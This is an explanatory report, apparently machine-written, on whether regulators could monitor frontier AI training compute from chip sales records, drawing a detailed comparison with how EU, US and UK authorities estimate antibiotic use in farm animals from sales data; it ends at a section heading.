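# Monitoring frontier AI training compute through supplier and chip sales data

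## What can sales records say about use, and what would have to be measured in AI?

Supplier-based monitoring means estimating how much of a product people use from its sellers' sales records. Regulators use it when there are few sellers but the users are too numerous or too scattered to report their own use. For example, health authorities want to know how much antibiotic farm animals receive, because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. They can't monitor every farm, so for years they have added up what drug companies and wholesalers sold.

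Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Training the largest AI models occupies thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A regulator cannot easily inspect a developer's data centres, but it can more easily ask for records from the few companies that sell the processors or rent them out. How much it could learn from those records about large training jobs, and who runs them, depends on how closely sales track use.

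### Sales data and use data

Sales data record what suppliers sold or shipped, usually as totals for a country or a period, while use data record who consumed what, and for what purpose. The European Medicines Agency's *European sales and use of antimicrobials for veterinary medicine* (2025) calls the two "complementary but distinct". Sales have long served as a proxy for consumption, but when a product is approved for several species, a sales total does not show which of them received it. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly warns that its figures give the volume sold, which is not necessarily the volume that animals received.

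Regulators accept this because sales data are much easier to collect. Of the 29 countries that sent the European Medicines Agency figures for 2024, 26 reported that their sales data had 98 to 100 percent coverage. Data on use come mainly from the records of individual veterinary practices, and only eight EU countries reached 90 percent coverage for cattle. Those eight hold 23 percent of the EU's cattle by weight.

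Sales and use differ partly because buyers keep stocks. Sales are a flow, an amount per period such as tonnes per year, while the drugs on a farm's shelves are a stock, the amount in place at one moment. Use in any year equals sales minus the increase in stocks and minus whatever was thrown away. Sales can therefore rise while use stays flat, if stocks grow. The European Medicines Agency's *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU* lists stockpiling as one possible cause of temporary swings in sales figures.

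### What a training run is, and how to count it

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. "Compute" is short for computing power. It can mean either the capacity of a set of chips or the total number of operations a job uses.

Frontier AI models are neural networks, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer using a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. For a language model, software runs text through the network, measures the error in its prediction of the next token (a word fragment), adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The final training run is the one that produces the released model, as distinct from experiments, failed runs and data generation. Inference means running a trained model to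 answer requests or do tasks. The same chips can run one enormous training job or a great many small inference jobs.

Training compute is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total measures the amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models, training takes about six operations per parameter per token for many language models. By that rule, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a small model, well below the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes "high-impact capabilities" and therefore potential systemic risk.

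Which compute counts toward a model's training total is partly a matter of convention. For the models it regulates most heavily, the European Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including samples that are later discarded. It lets developers leave out safety testing and failed experiments. The same chip could generate practice problems for a new model one day, which counts, and test the model's safety the next, which does not, and the chip's seller could not tell the difference.

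Chips differ greatly in speed, so counting them is a poor way to measure computing power. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, expresses an AI chip's rated speed as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, bases the conversion on peak speed with 8-bit numbers (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). By that measure, one H100e equals about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

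The H100e measures theoretical arithmetic capacity. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview page, reports that capacity for serving AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes these features, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Converting H100e into work done is uncertain because two fleets with the same total may be suited to different tasks.

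### Why regulators care about training compute

Regulators are interested in training compute because it gives a rough early indication of what a model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using it. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts but can test capabilities only afterwards. Outsiders can in principle check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a rule based on it falls on the best-funded companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that come from a concentrated supply chain and sit in large,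 power-hungry buildings.

Training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute every year, and some newer models gain much of their skill from longer reasoning during use, which training totals miss. Erben and colleagues concede both points. They also say the line between training and inference is disappearing, because in some current methods a model produces large numbers of trial answers, which is inference, and then learns from the best of them, which is training. They conclude that a compute threshold works best for identifying the ten or twenty most advanced models and works badly as a marker of a fixed level of capability. Supplier-based monitoring is also more promising for identifying the most advanced models, since the largest jobs need the largest orders of chips.

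### From chip designer to AI developer

The supply chain for this compute is short. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates it. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, with eight per server in a common H100 design, and Nvidia also sells some finished servers itself. Cloud firms, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install the servers in data centres and rent them out. The AI developer at the end of the chain may rent chips, own them, or do both.

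Very few companies are at the start of the AI chip supply chain. Epoch AI tracks six designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon) and believes that all the others together account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. It says its research on the smaller firms is fairly shallow, but even if their share were twice as high, the six designers' accounts would cover four-fifths of the total. Every regulator of farm drugs has more companies to question. The main attraction of supplier reporting for AI is that a rule applying to half a dozen designers and a few cloud firms would cover most of the market without requiring visits to developers.

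Sales are harder to count than the chain suggests, however. One chip can be sold three times before anyone switches it on, from manufacturer to designer to server maker to cloud firm, so a regulator who added up every company's sales would count it three times. Some chips never reach an open market. Google designs its TPUs at a high level and buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which completes the design and orders the chips from TSMC. The only sale on record is then from Broadcom to Google, even if an outside customer does the computing.

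Amazon's chips show that the buyer of a chip may not be its user. You et al. estimate that two data centres that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Anthropic rents that capacity, so even a perfect ledger of chip purchases would list the chips under Amazon, which also designed them. Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset on chip users for this reason, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

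### Two accounting relations

Two pieces of bookkeeping connect a chip sale to a training run. The first gives the installed base, meaning the AI chips that are in place and working at a given date:

K = S − R − W − D

Here K is the installed base, S is all chips sold up to that date, R is chips that owners have retired, W is chips that buyers have received or paid for but not yet put to use, and D is chips lost to diversion. Chips are diverted when they are moved from their declared buyer or destination to another one, in breach of rules or contracts. A diverted chip still computes somewhere, so D is zero for the world as a whole. D matters for a single country or company, and it is negative for the place that receives the chips.

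The effect of chip retirement and deployment lag on estimates of compute in use depends on how fast sales are growing. Deployment lag is the time between the recorded sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that pace, chips more than four years old would make up less than 3 percent of all the compute ever sold, so errors about retirement would have little effect. The last three months of sales would make up about a fifth of the total, and a three-month lag would leave all of that idle. If growth slowed, the lag would matter less and retirement would matter more.

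The second relation gives the compute of a single run. The European Commission recommends it to developers who want to estimate their own totals from hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

A run's compute in FLOP (C) is the number of chips working on it (N) multiplied by each chip's rated speed (H), the share of that speed the job achieves, called utilisation (U), and the length of the run in seconds (L). In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

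Sales data supply some of these terms and not others:

| Term | Do chip sales data supply it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| S, chips sold | Yes, directly or through revenue and prices | Manufacturers' output |
| R, chips retired | No | Owners' records, or an assumed lifespan |
| W, chips waiting | No | Records of data-centre construction and power supply |
| D, chips diverted | No, only the declared buyer | Customs records, inspections, investigations |
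| N, chips in the run | An upper limit at best | Allocation records of the developer or cloud firm |
| H, rated speed | Yes, if the records name the chip model | Published specifications |
| U, utilisation | No | The developer's own measurements |
| L, length of the run | No | Developers' logs or cloud bills |

H also depends on the number format. The Commission's 989 trillion is the H100's rating for 16-bit numbers, while the chip's 8-bit rating, which Epoch AI uses as the basis for its H100e, is about twice as high. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of format. An analyst who starts from a total in H100e and guesses the format wrongly will therefore be off by a factor of about two, in addition to any other errors.

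The larger difficulty is inferring N from K. Suppose a supplier's books show 50,000 H100s going to one company. At the Commission's figures for speed and utilisation, those chips could perform roughly 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year of uninterrupted work, enough for seven runs of 10^26 FLOP or one run several times that size. But the company might also have done no training and used the chips all year to answer customers' questions, so the sale gives only a loose upper bound on the size of a run. Cloud bills are more informative, because a firm that charges by the chip-hour records N × L for each customer. However, Erben and colleagues judge that estimates of a customer's total compute from such records also give only an upper bound on the size of a run.

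### A dose and a chip

Antibiotics are a useful comparison because their regulators face a similar problem. In both fields, a modest number of suppliers serve users whose activity is hard to observe, and the product has several possible uses, only some of which worry regulators. Sales of a drug approved for both pigs and cattle don't show which animals received it, just as sales of a chip suited to both training and inference don't show which it was used for. Unlike AI, antibiotics have years of sales records and, increasingly, data on use to compare with them.

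Unlike a dose of a veterinary drug, a chip can be used repeatedly after it is sold. Stockpiling can shift drug use from one year to the next, but drugs expire, so total use over several years stays close to total sales, apart from waste and illicit trade. A chip typically lasts three to six years, according to Epoch AI, and Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* finds that earlier generations were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four. During that time, a chip's owner can switch it between inference and training within hours, and sales records would not show the change.

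Chip sales add to the stock of chips already available for training. If sales stopped, the world could go on training models at the present rate for years, whereas antibiotic treatment would end once existing supplies ran out. A single developer could also make its next training run considerably larger without buying more chips, by using those that now serve its customers.

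## How do governments estimate antibiotic use in animals from sales?

Governments count the packs of antibiotics that suppliers sell, convert them into a weight of active drug, and divide that by the total weight of the animals that could have received it. The result depends heavily on how they calculate the animals' weight. When the European Union changed its method for this, its headline figure nearly halved, even though sales had not changed.

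### From packs to tonnes

The European system began as a voluntary project called European Surveillance of Veterinary Antimicrobial Consumption (ESVAC), which grew from nine countries to 31 and ended in November 2023. Under its successor, European Sales and Use of Antimicrobials for veterinary medicine (ESUAvet), an EU regulation requires all 27 member states, Iceland and Norway to send yearly figures to the European Medicines Agency.

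Each country decides which suppliers to collect sales figures from. For 2024, 18 countries collected them from wholesalers and 12 from marketing authorisation holders, the companies licensed to market a drug. Six asked feed mills, and a few asked pharmacies, vets or retailers. Some countries combine figures from several of these sources.

EU law allows only authorised distributors to sell veterinary medicines, so every government can list all the businesses it needs to ask, which is why coverage is nearly complete. However, countries usually express coverage as the share of those businesses that sent in figures. Coverage of 98 percent can therefore include figures that nobody checked against a second source.

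Suppliers count the packs of each product sold, and countries enter those numbers in a form already filled in with product details from an EU database of veterinary medicines. Multiplying pack size by strength by the number of packs gives the weight of active drug. For example, a one-kilogram tub of powder that is 10 percent antibiotic contains 100 grams of it, so 50,000 tubs contain five tonnes. A wrong strength in the database would distort the total for every pack of that product, so the agency and the reporting countries did extensive work correcting entries in the first year. Those corrections carry over, and the second year took much less work.

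The software then assigns each product to food-producing animals or to other animals, mainly pets. If a product has a withdrawal period, the time a farmer must wait after treatment before selling an animal's meat or milk, all its sales count toward food-producing animals. Some of those packs go to pets or fur farms, so the agency thinks its figures for other animals may be slightly too low. In 2024 the EU total was 4,402.8 tonnes, of which 4,338.0 counted toward food-producing animals.

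Because each record names a product, analysts can break the total down by type of drug and by how farmers give it. About 86 percent of 2024 sales for food-producing animals were in forms meant mostly for treating whole groups, such as powders for feed and solutions for drinking water. Sales of premixes, which go into feed, fell 17.4 percent per kilogram of animal, while sales of oral solutions rose 12.6 percent. According to the European Medicines Agency, farmers have more often used premixes to prevent disease and tend to give oral solutions during acute illness and for shorter periods. Sales records can therefore give some indication of why farmers used a drug when different purposes call for different products.

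### Dividing by the weight of the animals

A country with more livestock will usually buy more antibiotics, so tonnage alone is a poor guide to how heavily its farmers rely on them. ESUAvet adjusts for this with a ratio:

mg/kg = active drug sold (mg) ÷ animal biomass (kg)

Biomass is calculated by multiplying the number of animals of each kind by their average weight, then adding up the results. One tonne of drug per million tonnes of animals equals one milligram per kilogram. The EU had about 94.1 million tonnes of food-producing animals in 2024, so 4,338.0 tonnes of antibiotics works out at 46.1 mg/kg.

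ESVAC's reports used a different denominator, the population correction unit (PCU). One PCU also represents one kilogram of animal, but it is based on the animal's estimated weight at treatment, which tends to be lower than its weight at slaughter. ESUAvet instead uses average live weights derived from slaughter statistics, and it counts some kinds of animal that ESVAC left out. The agency switched partly because treatment weights were hard to find for the animals it was adding. It also wanted to match the method of the World Organisation for Animal Health.

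Changing the denominator roughly halves the 2024 result. The agency applied both methods to that year's data and got nearly the same tonnage of antibiotics, but the new method gives 46.1 mg/kg, while the old one gives 89.6 mg/PCU. Dividing 4,338 tonnes by 89.6 mg/PCU gives a total animal weight of about 48 million tonnes under the old method, roughly half of the 94.1 million under the new one.

Mixing the two series would greatly overstate the EU's progress. In 2020 the European Commission set a goal of halving sales by 2030, from 118.3 mg/PCU in 2018 to 59.2. Comparing the new figure of 46.1 with the old baseline would suggest that sales had fallen 61 percent and the target had already been met. Under the old method, sales had fallen 24.3 percent by 2024. The agency still calculates mg/PCU every year solely to track progress toward this goal.

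Even within a single method, the ratio can change without any change in sales, because it also depends on biomass. In 2024 the ratio rose 5.1 percent, but tonnage rose only 4.1 percent. The rest of the increase came from a 1.0 percent fall in biomass.

Comparing countries is even riskier. Sales in 2024 ranged from 1.8 mg/kg in Norway to 112.9 mg/kg in Cyprus, but the agency advises against ranking countries by sales because they keep different animals and face different diseases.

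The numerator, the tonnage of antibiotics sold, is also an imperfect measure of use because doses differ between drugs, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. If vets switch to a more potent antibiotic, tonnage falls even if they treat just as many animals. Counting chips in H100-equivalents avoids the similar error of treating all chips as equally powerful.

### Reports by drug companies in the United States and Britain

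In the United States, a 2008 law requires sponsors, the companies that make the drugs and hold the approvals for them, to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every year how much of each antimicrobial ingredient they sold or distributed for food-producing animals. Figures for each calendar year are due by 31 March of the next, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers* on its annual summary. The FDA notes in a filing on the reporting rules that sponsors must also keep separate distribution records for every month.

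At first, sponsors only had to list the species on each product's label. Starting with the 2016 data, they have also had to estimate how much they sold for use in cattle, pigs, chickens and turkeys, a breakdown that European sales data don't include. But a company that sells through distributors may not know which farms bought its drugs. In 2022 the FDA added a series that adjusts sales for animal biomass, using Department of Agriculture data on animal numbers and weights.

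Little of what American drug sponsors report selling goes to animals the law does not cover. In 2024 there were more than 118 medically important products on the market, meaning antimicrobials that also matter in human medicine, and the FDA counts only nine that are also approved for companion animals. Seven of these are approved for dogs, cats or horses, and they made up less than 1 percent of sales by weight. The other two are feed products also approved for parrots and their relatives. AI chips have no comparable label showing whether they are for training or inference.

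Britain's Veterinary Medicines Directorate publishes the *UK Veterinary Antibiotic Resistance and Sales Surveillance Report*, or VARSS. Drug companies must supply the sales figures by law (AbuOun, Broadfoot and colleagues, 2025). The figures cover only products with a UK authorisation, so they leave out antibiotics that vets bring in through a special import scheme.

Britain also changed its metrics in the report on 2024 to match those of neighbouring countries more closely. AbuOun and colleagues caution that the mg/kg figures look different from earlier ones, although the trends are the same. They also advise against using mg/kg to compare different kinds of farming. A chicken farm raises several flocks a year and each flock adds to the biomass, whereas a dairy cow counts once. The chicken farm's figure therefore looks lower for the same amount of drug per kilogram of animal in the barn.

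### When there are too few sellers to publish

American law protects sponsors' commercial secrets. The FDA names no company in its summary, and it publishes a separate figure for a drug class only if at least three sponsors sell it. It combines classes with fewer sponsors into one total.

The threshold is three because a total covering fewer companies would reveal an individual company's sales. If one company sells a class of drug, the class total is that company's sales. If two companies sell it, each can subtract its own sales from the total to learn the other's. With three sellers, each can learn only the combined sales of the other two, although two companies could still work out the third's sales by sharing their own.

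The FDA still receives every sponsor's figures, so the rule limits only what the public learns. The same rule would hide much more if applied to AI chips. TPUs and Trainium each have a single designer, so a table of sales by chip family would be mostly blank. A regulator could publish a combined total for all designers in H100-equivalents, but outsiders could not see which chips it included or check the conversion.

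### What the sales figures have shown

| | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year of data | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Sales for food-producing animals | 46.1 mg/kg | About 7.1 million kg | 15.9 mg/kg |
| Change from the year before | +5.1% | +16% | +2% |
| Longer trend | −24.3% since 2018, in mg/PCU | −27% since 2015, by weight | −56% since 2014, in mg/kg |

The best-known result comes from Europe, where antibiotic sales for food-producing animals fell by 50 percent between 2011 and 2022, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Understanding the first report of sales and use of antimicrobials in animals* (2025), a presentation for vets. Sales of polymyxins, a class that includes the last-resort drug colistin, fell by 81 percent.

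Sales then rose about 5 percent in 2023, but the agency puts this down mainly to countries changing their data providers and to under-reporting in 2022. If suppliers failed to report some sales in 2022, the fall up to that year was a little smaller than 50 percent, but it would still be around 47 percent even if missing reports explain the whole 2023 rise.

The 2024 rise looks more like a real increase, since the agency attributes it mainly to higher sales volumes. Oral solutions accounted for most of the rise. The agency says it will need more years of data to tell whether the long decline has ended. It also says a country generally needs three or four years of sales data for a valid baseline, so a new reporting system is unlikely to produce a reliable trend at first.

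The European Medicines Agency plans to publish its report on each year's data before 31 December of the following year, according to its *European Sales and Use of Antimicrobials for Veterinary Medicine (ESUAvet) annual surveillance* page. It published the 2024 data on 9 December 2025. The report on 2025 data had apparently not come out by early December 2026.

American sales peaked in 2015. In January 2017, FDA limits ended the use of medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster and put the drugs' use in feed and water under veterinary oversight. Sales fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, according to *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026) by the advocacy group Farm Forward. They then stayed fairly stable until the 16 percent jump in 2024, which still left them 27 percent below the peak, according to the FDA.

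The 2024 total appears to be about 7.1 million kg, based on a 16 percent rise from 2023. *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, puts 2023 sales at 6.1 million kg. The FDA's question-and-answer page gives the 2024 total as 6,127,991 kg, but that seems to be the 2023 figure.

Disease outbreaks in poultry and dairy cattle may explain part of the jump. The FDA mentions the outbreaks but says it has limited information on why farmers use these drugs, because the country has no nationally representative data on use.

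Farm Forward calculates from the FDA's breakdown by species that sales for turkeys rose 33 percent per kilogram of animal in 2024, to 255 mg/kg. Between 2016 and 2024 they rose 14 percent, while sales for chickens fell 55 percent. Farm Forward campaigns against intensive farming, and singling out turkeys helps its case, but anyone can repeat the calculation from public data. The result depends on how well sponsors estimated which species received their drugs.

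Britain has the most recent data. EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026) reports that sales rose by 0.3 mg/kg in 2025. Antibiotics of the highest priority for human medicine made up 0.4 percent of the total.

### Why suppliers report so fully

The European system helps show how much legal duties matter, because only some of its reporting is compulsory. All 29 countries reported the compulsory figures on antibiotic sales, but only 17 reported the optional ones, which cover products such as antifungals and skin treatments. Seven of those 17 had incomplete or unknown coverage. The European Medicines Agency considers the optional data of limited use for EU-wide analysis. Voluntary reporting can still get a system started, as it did with ESVAC, but bringing in 31 countries took years.

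Product authorisation also helps governments estimate use from sales. A government that must approve each drug knows its strength and who may sell it, and separate national approvals discourage buyers from moving drugs across borders. The FDA believes that distributors seldom export American-labelled products, because farmers elsewhere would normally use drugs approved in their own country.

AI chips need no comparable approval, so a regulator would have to draw up its own list of sellers and resellers. The same chip works in any country, so the regulator could not assume that chips would stay in the country where a supplier first sold them. Converting units into computing power is straightforward, because chip specifications are public.

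Common units and regular publication make the figures useful to people outside government. Every European country describes its products in the same codes and reports packs in the same format, so the agency can add up the figures. Because the figures are published, the EU could set a numerical target and Farm Forward could find the rise in antibiotic use in turkeys.

The public figures are slow to appear, however. The FDA released its 2024 data on 5 December 2025, according to 3tres3's *Spike in U.S. antimicrobial sales for food-producing animals in 2024* (2025), and the European and British reports also appear about eleven months after the year ends. That is soon enough to track resistance, which builds up over years, but too late to monitor AI training, because a developer could buy chips in January, train a model on them and release it before the supplier's annual report was due.

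## How far do antibiotic sales depart from use on farms?

In most countries with good farm records, the weight of antibiotics sold in a year is within about 10 percent of the weight that vets and farmers record using. The gap can be much wider for a single species, farm or year, and sometimes the error is in the farm records rather than the sales figures.

### Why the two figures differ

Farmers and vets don't always use a drug in the year they buy it. In Britain, sales of certain tetracyclines were high late in 2010, and buyers probably used them in 2011, according to the *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion on measures to reduce the need to use antimicrobial agents*, a report by the EU's medicines and food safety agencies. Sales would then have overstated use in 2010 and understated it in 2011, but the two-year total would have been about right.

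Shortages also encourage stockpiling. German authorities gave stockpiling as one possible reason sales rose 6.4 percent per kilogram of animal in 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency. In Luxembourg sales fell 17.6 percent that year, and officials there suspect a new reporting law led buyers to keep smaller stocks. If so, monitoring changed sales without necessarily changing treatment.

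Waste also makes sales higher than use, and this difference doesn't even out over time. Britain's Veterinary Medicines Directorate says sales generally overestimate use because buyers don't use everything they buy, according to News Anyway's *UK animal antibiotic sales rise 2% but stay 56% below decade-ago levels* (2026). *Antimicrobial prescription data in Danish national database validated against treatment records* compared the treatment records of eight organic pig herds with VetStat, Denmark's national database of veterinary medicines. VetStat overstated use in seven of them. Danish law requires farmers to discard leftover antibiotics, but 11 percent of the farmers said their vet prescribed the leftovers again. Eight organic herds are too few to correct the figures for the whole country.

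Purchases abroad add to a country's antibiotic use without adding to its sales. Belgium and Luxembourg's sales figures leave out drugs that their farmers and vets buy in other EU countries, and neither country knows how large that share is. Belgium expects its first data on these purchases in 2028. Portugal's figures also omit medicated feed from abroad. In Ireland and Slovakia, sales can instead exceed use, because neither country can subtract drugs that buyers later resell to other EU countries.

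When a drug is approved for several species, an accurate national sales total can still be misleading about use in any one of them. British sales rose 2 percent in 2025, but recorded use in pigs fell 11 percent, and use in poultry reared for meat was the lowest on record. The extra sales may have gone to cattle and sheep, whose antibiotic use is mostly unrecorded in Britain, or into stocks, but the sales total doesn't show which.

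### Why weight is a poor measure of treatment

Because doses differ between drugs, even a perfect record of tonnes used would not reliably show how often farmers treat their animals. Merle and Meyer‐Kühling (2019), in *Sales data as a measure of antibiotics usage*, give the standard daily dose for poultry as 81 milligrams per kilogram of bird for tylosin and 5.1 for colistin. A farmer who switched from tylosin to colistin could treat the same birds for the same number of days with 94 percent less drug by weight. The fall in sales would look like an improvement, but wider use of a last-resort drug could harm public health. Fluoroquinolones and the newer cephalosporins, which are also very important in human medicine, have low doses too.

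Analysts can correct for dose by counting defined daily doses. A defined daily dose is a standard amount for one day's treatment, in milligrams per kilogram of animal, and it is specific to a drug, a species and a way of giving the drug. The number of doses is:

number of daily doses = amount of drug (mg) ÷ defined daily dose (mg/kg)

Dividing the weight of a drug by its defined daily dose per kilogram gives the number of kilograms of animal that it could treat for one day. Merle and Meyer‐Kühling give the example of 100 chickens, each weighing 0.8 kg, with a respiratory disease. A vet could treat them with tylosin at 100 mg/kg a day for three days, which takes 24 grams, or with a combination of lincomycin and spectinomycin at 51 mg/kg a day in total for four days, which takes 16.3 grams. The combination weighs about a third less, but it amounts to 534 defined daily doses against 296 for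 tylosin, or 80 percent more, because the two drugs are counted separately and the birds take them for longer.

This method assumes a standard dose, which vets don't always follow. In the example, the vet gives tylosin at 100 mg/kg instead of the assumed 81. Counting the treatments actually given would avoid the assumption, but it requires records of how many animals received each drug and for how many days. Standard doses also vary by species, so an analyst must estimate which species received each drug before converting national sales into doses.

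### Sales and recorded use in the same year

The European Medicines Agency now publishes antibiotic sales and recorded use for the same countries and years. In the 2024 collection, seven countries reported use data with at least 90 percent coverage for all four species (cattle, pigs, chickens and turkeys). The table compares their total recorded use with sales for all food-producing animals. The 2023 sales figure comes from multiplying each country's sales in mg/kg by its animal biomass.

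| Country | Sales, 2024 (tonnes) | Recorded use in four species, 2024 (tonnes) | Use as a share of sales, 2024 | Use as a share of sales, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 16.8 | 9.5 | 57% | 91% |
| Czechia | 29.7 | 22.6 | 76% | 74% |
| Denmark | 78.4 | 77.0 | 98% | 108% |
| Italy | 466.7 | 429.0 | 92% | 93% |
| Netherlands | 117.6 | 108.7 | 92% | 99% |
| Slovenia | 4.6 | 4.2 | 90% | 89% |
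| Spain | 1,249.5 | 1,259.6 | 101% | 90% |

The shares should be somewhat below 100 percent, because sales also include drugs for sheep, goats, horses, fish and other species. The Netherlands probably offers the best test. Its sales figures come from drug companies and its use data from vets, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. In 2024, Dutch vets recorded 8 percent less than the companies sold, and the four species make up 97 percent of the country's livestock by weight. Other species may explain part of the difference, and stocks, waste or missing records may explain the rest.

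Agreement between sales and use data is weaker evidence that sales match use on farms in Denmark and Spain, because the comparison there is partly between two sets of sales records. Danish pharmacies supply the sales figures and much of the use data, and Spain's use data come from pharmacies and other retailers. Danish recorded use was still 8 percent higher than sales in 2023, which could reflect stocks from the year before or a reporting error.

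Norway's sales are also higher than its recorded use. *Quality assessment of antibiotic use data in the Norwegian veterinary prescription register* compared what vets and pharmacies reported to the national register in 2023 with national sales. The register contained 85 percent of sales overall, with 91 percent for tablets, 86 percent for injections and 78 percent for products put into the udder. The study treats the shortfall as missing reports, which assumes everything sold was used, but unfinished bottles and growing stocks would also produce a shortfall.

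French researchers found a wider gap for pigs. *Reliable estimation of antimicrobial use and its evolution between 2010 and 2013* compared a sample of pig farms with the national sales report, using a measure of exposure that accounts for dose and length of treatment. In 2010, exposure estimated from national sales was 1.22, 39 percent higher than the 0.88 on the sampled farms. In 2013 it was 0.96, 17 percent higher than the farms' 0.82. Neither difference was statistically significant. Part of the gap may come from the sales estimate, which depends on how much of each product sold for several species the analysts assign to pigs.

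Both French sources show that exposure fell between 2010 and 2013, by 21 percent in the sales data and by 7 percent in the farm sample.

### Errors in the use data

Denmark built VetStat because sales figures couldn't show which species received the drugs. Until 2001 the Danish Medicines Agency got its data from drug companies and importers. After an EU conference on resistance in Copenhagen in 1998, the government decided to monitor all veterinary use of prescription medicines in detail, and work on VetStat began in 2000. When drugs are for animals raised for food, pharmacies, feed mills and vets report the farm, species, age group, type of disease, medicine, amount, date of purchase and prescribing vet, according to the *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*.

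VetStat records the date a drug was purchased, so it mostly tracks what reaches the farm rather than what animals receive. Many other systems do the same. Broadfoot (2026), who leads the antibiotic usage team at Britain's Veterinary Medicines Directorate, defines use data to include amounts that vets prescribe or suppliers dispense and deliver, as well as amounts that animals receive. Much of what governments call use data is sales data from further down the supply chain, with the farm and species recorded.

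VetStat works much less well for pets. *Monitoring antimicrobial usage in companion animals* tried to measure antibiotic sales for Danish pets with it. The records under the database's code for companion animals included products licensed only for livestock and left out much of what pets received. The researchers had to retrieve a large part of the missing sales from another code and sort the products by licence by hand. They still could not include injections vets gave in their own clinics.

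Antibiotic sales differ from use on farms mainly because vets buy stock for their practices, and VetStat doesn't record a species for those sales. Vets later report the treatments they give to livestock, but not those they give to pets. Some records also have missing or incorrect practice numbers. Similarly, a record of a chip sale to a cloud firm doesn't show who will eventually use the chips.

Newer systems contain larger errors. Romania recorded 376 tonnes of use in the four species in 2024, almost twice its total sales of 196 tonnes for food-producing animals. Its recorded use in cattle fell from 187 tonnes to 25 in a year. Croatia reported complete coverage in both years, but its recorded use in chickens fell from 2.9 tonnes to 0.33. Sales figures helped expose the Romanian error but are less useful for Croatia, which says it under-reported its sales in both years.

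Belgium's figures are harder to interpret. Recorded use in the four species was about 133 tonnes in 2023, a third more than sales, and 111 tonnes in 2024, slightly less than sales. Belgium also lowered its estimate of coverage for pigs from 100 percent to between 60 and 70 percent. If the 2024 coverage estimates for all four species describe the share of drug weight that Belgium recorded, true use that year was between 137 and 160 tonnes, or 20 to 40 percent more than sales. Belgians may buy a great deal abroad, or the coverage estimates may be wrong, and there is no way to tell until Belgium has data on foreign purchases.

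### Splitting national sales among species

Analysts without farm records can estimate which species received the drugs in several ways, the safest of which is to look at the type of product. Only dairy cows normally receive antibiotics through the udder, so *Current antimicrobial use in farm animals in the Republic of Ireland* assigns sales of those products to dairy farming. However, most forms of antibiotic are used in several kinds of farming, and the study found no data from which to estimate use in sheep. Britain estimates from sales data that antibiotic sales have fallen 54 percent for dogs and 17 percent for cats since 2014, but it has not collected data on actual use to check those figures.

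American drug companies must estimate their antibiotic sales by species, but nobody can check these estimates because federal agencies don't collect national data from individual farms. *A Review of the Effectiveness of Current US Policies on Antimicrobial Use* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended collecting such data. Producers generally regard their antibiotic use as confidential business information.

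An analyst could also divide sales among species in proportion to their total weight, assuming that every kilogram of animal receives the same amount. This can be badly wrong. Chickens make up 17 percent of the combined weight of Spain's four main species, so the method assigns them about 211 of the 1,260 tonnes that Spain recorded in 2024, but they received 29.5 tonnes. It assigns pigs 757 tonnes, but they received 1,135. In the Netherlands, the method instead overestimates use in pigs, and it assigns cattle 41 tonnes when recorded use was 59. A correction based on one country would therefore make the estimate worse in the other.

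If some species have good records, subtracting their use from total sales gives an estimate for the others. Ireland had no data on cattle in 2023 or 2024, but it reported more than 90 percent coverage for pigs and chickens. Subtracting its recorded use in pigs, chickens and turkeys from sales leaves about 41 tonnes for cattle, sheep and other animals in 2023 and 16 tonnes in 2024. Ireland's livestock and total sales hardly changed. The estimate fell almost entirely because recorded use in pigs rose from 32 to 57 tonnes. Any error in the pig records, change in stocks or resale abroad affects the estimate for cattle and the other remaining animals.

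### The EU's staged collection of use data

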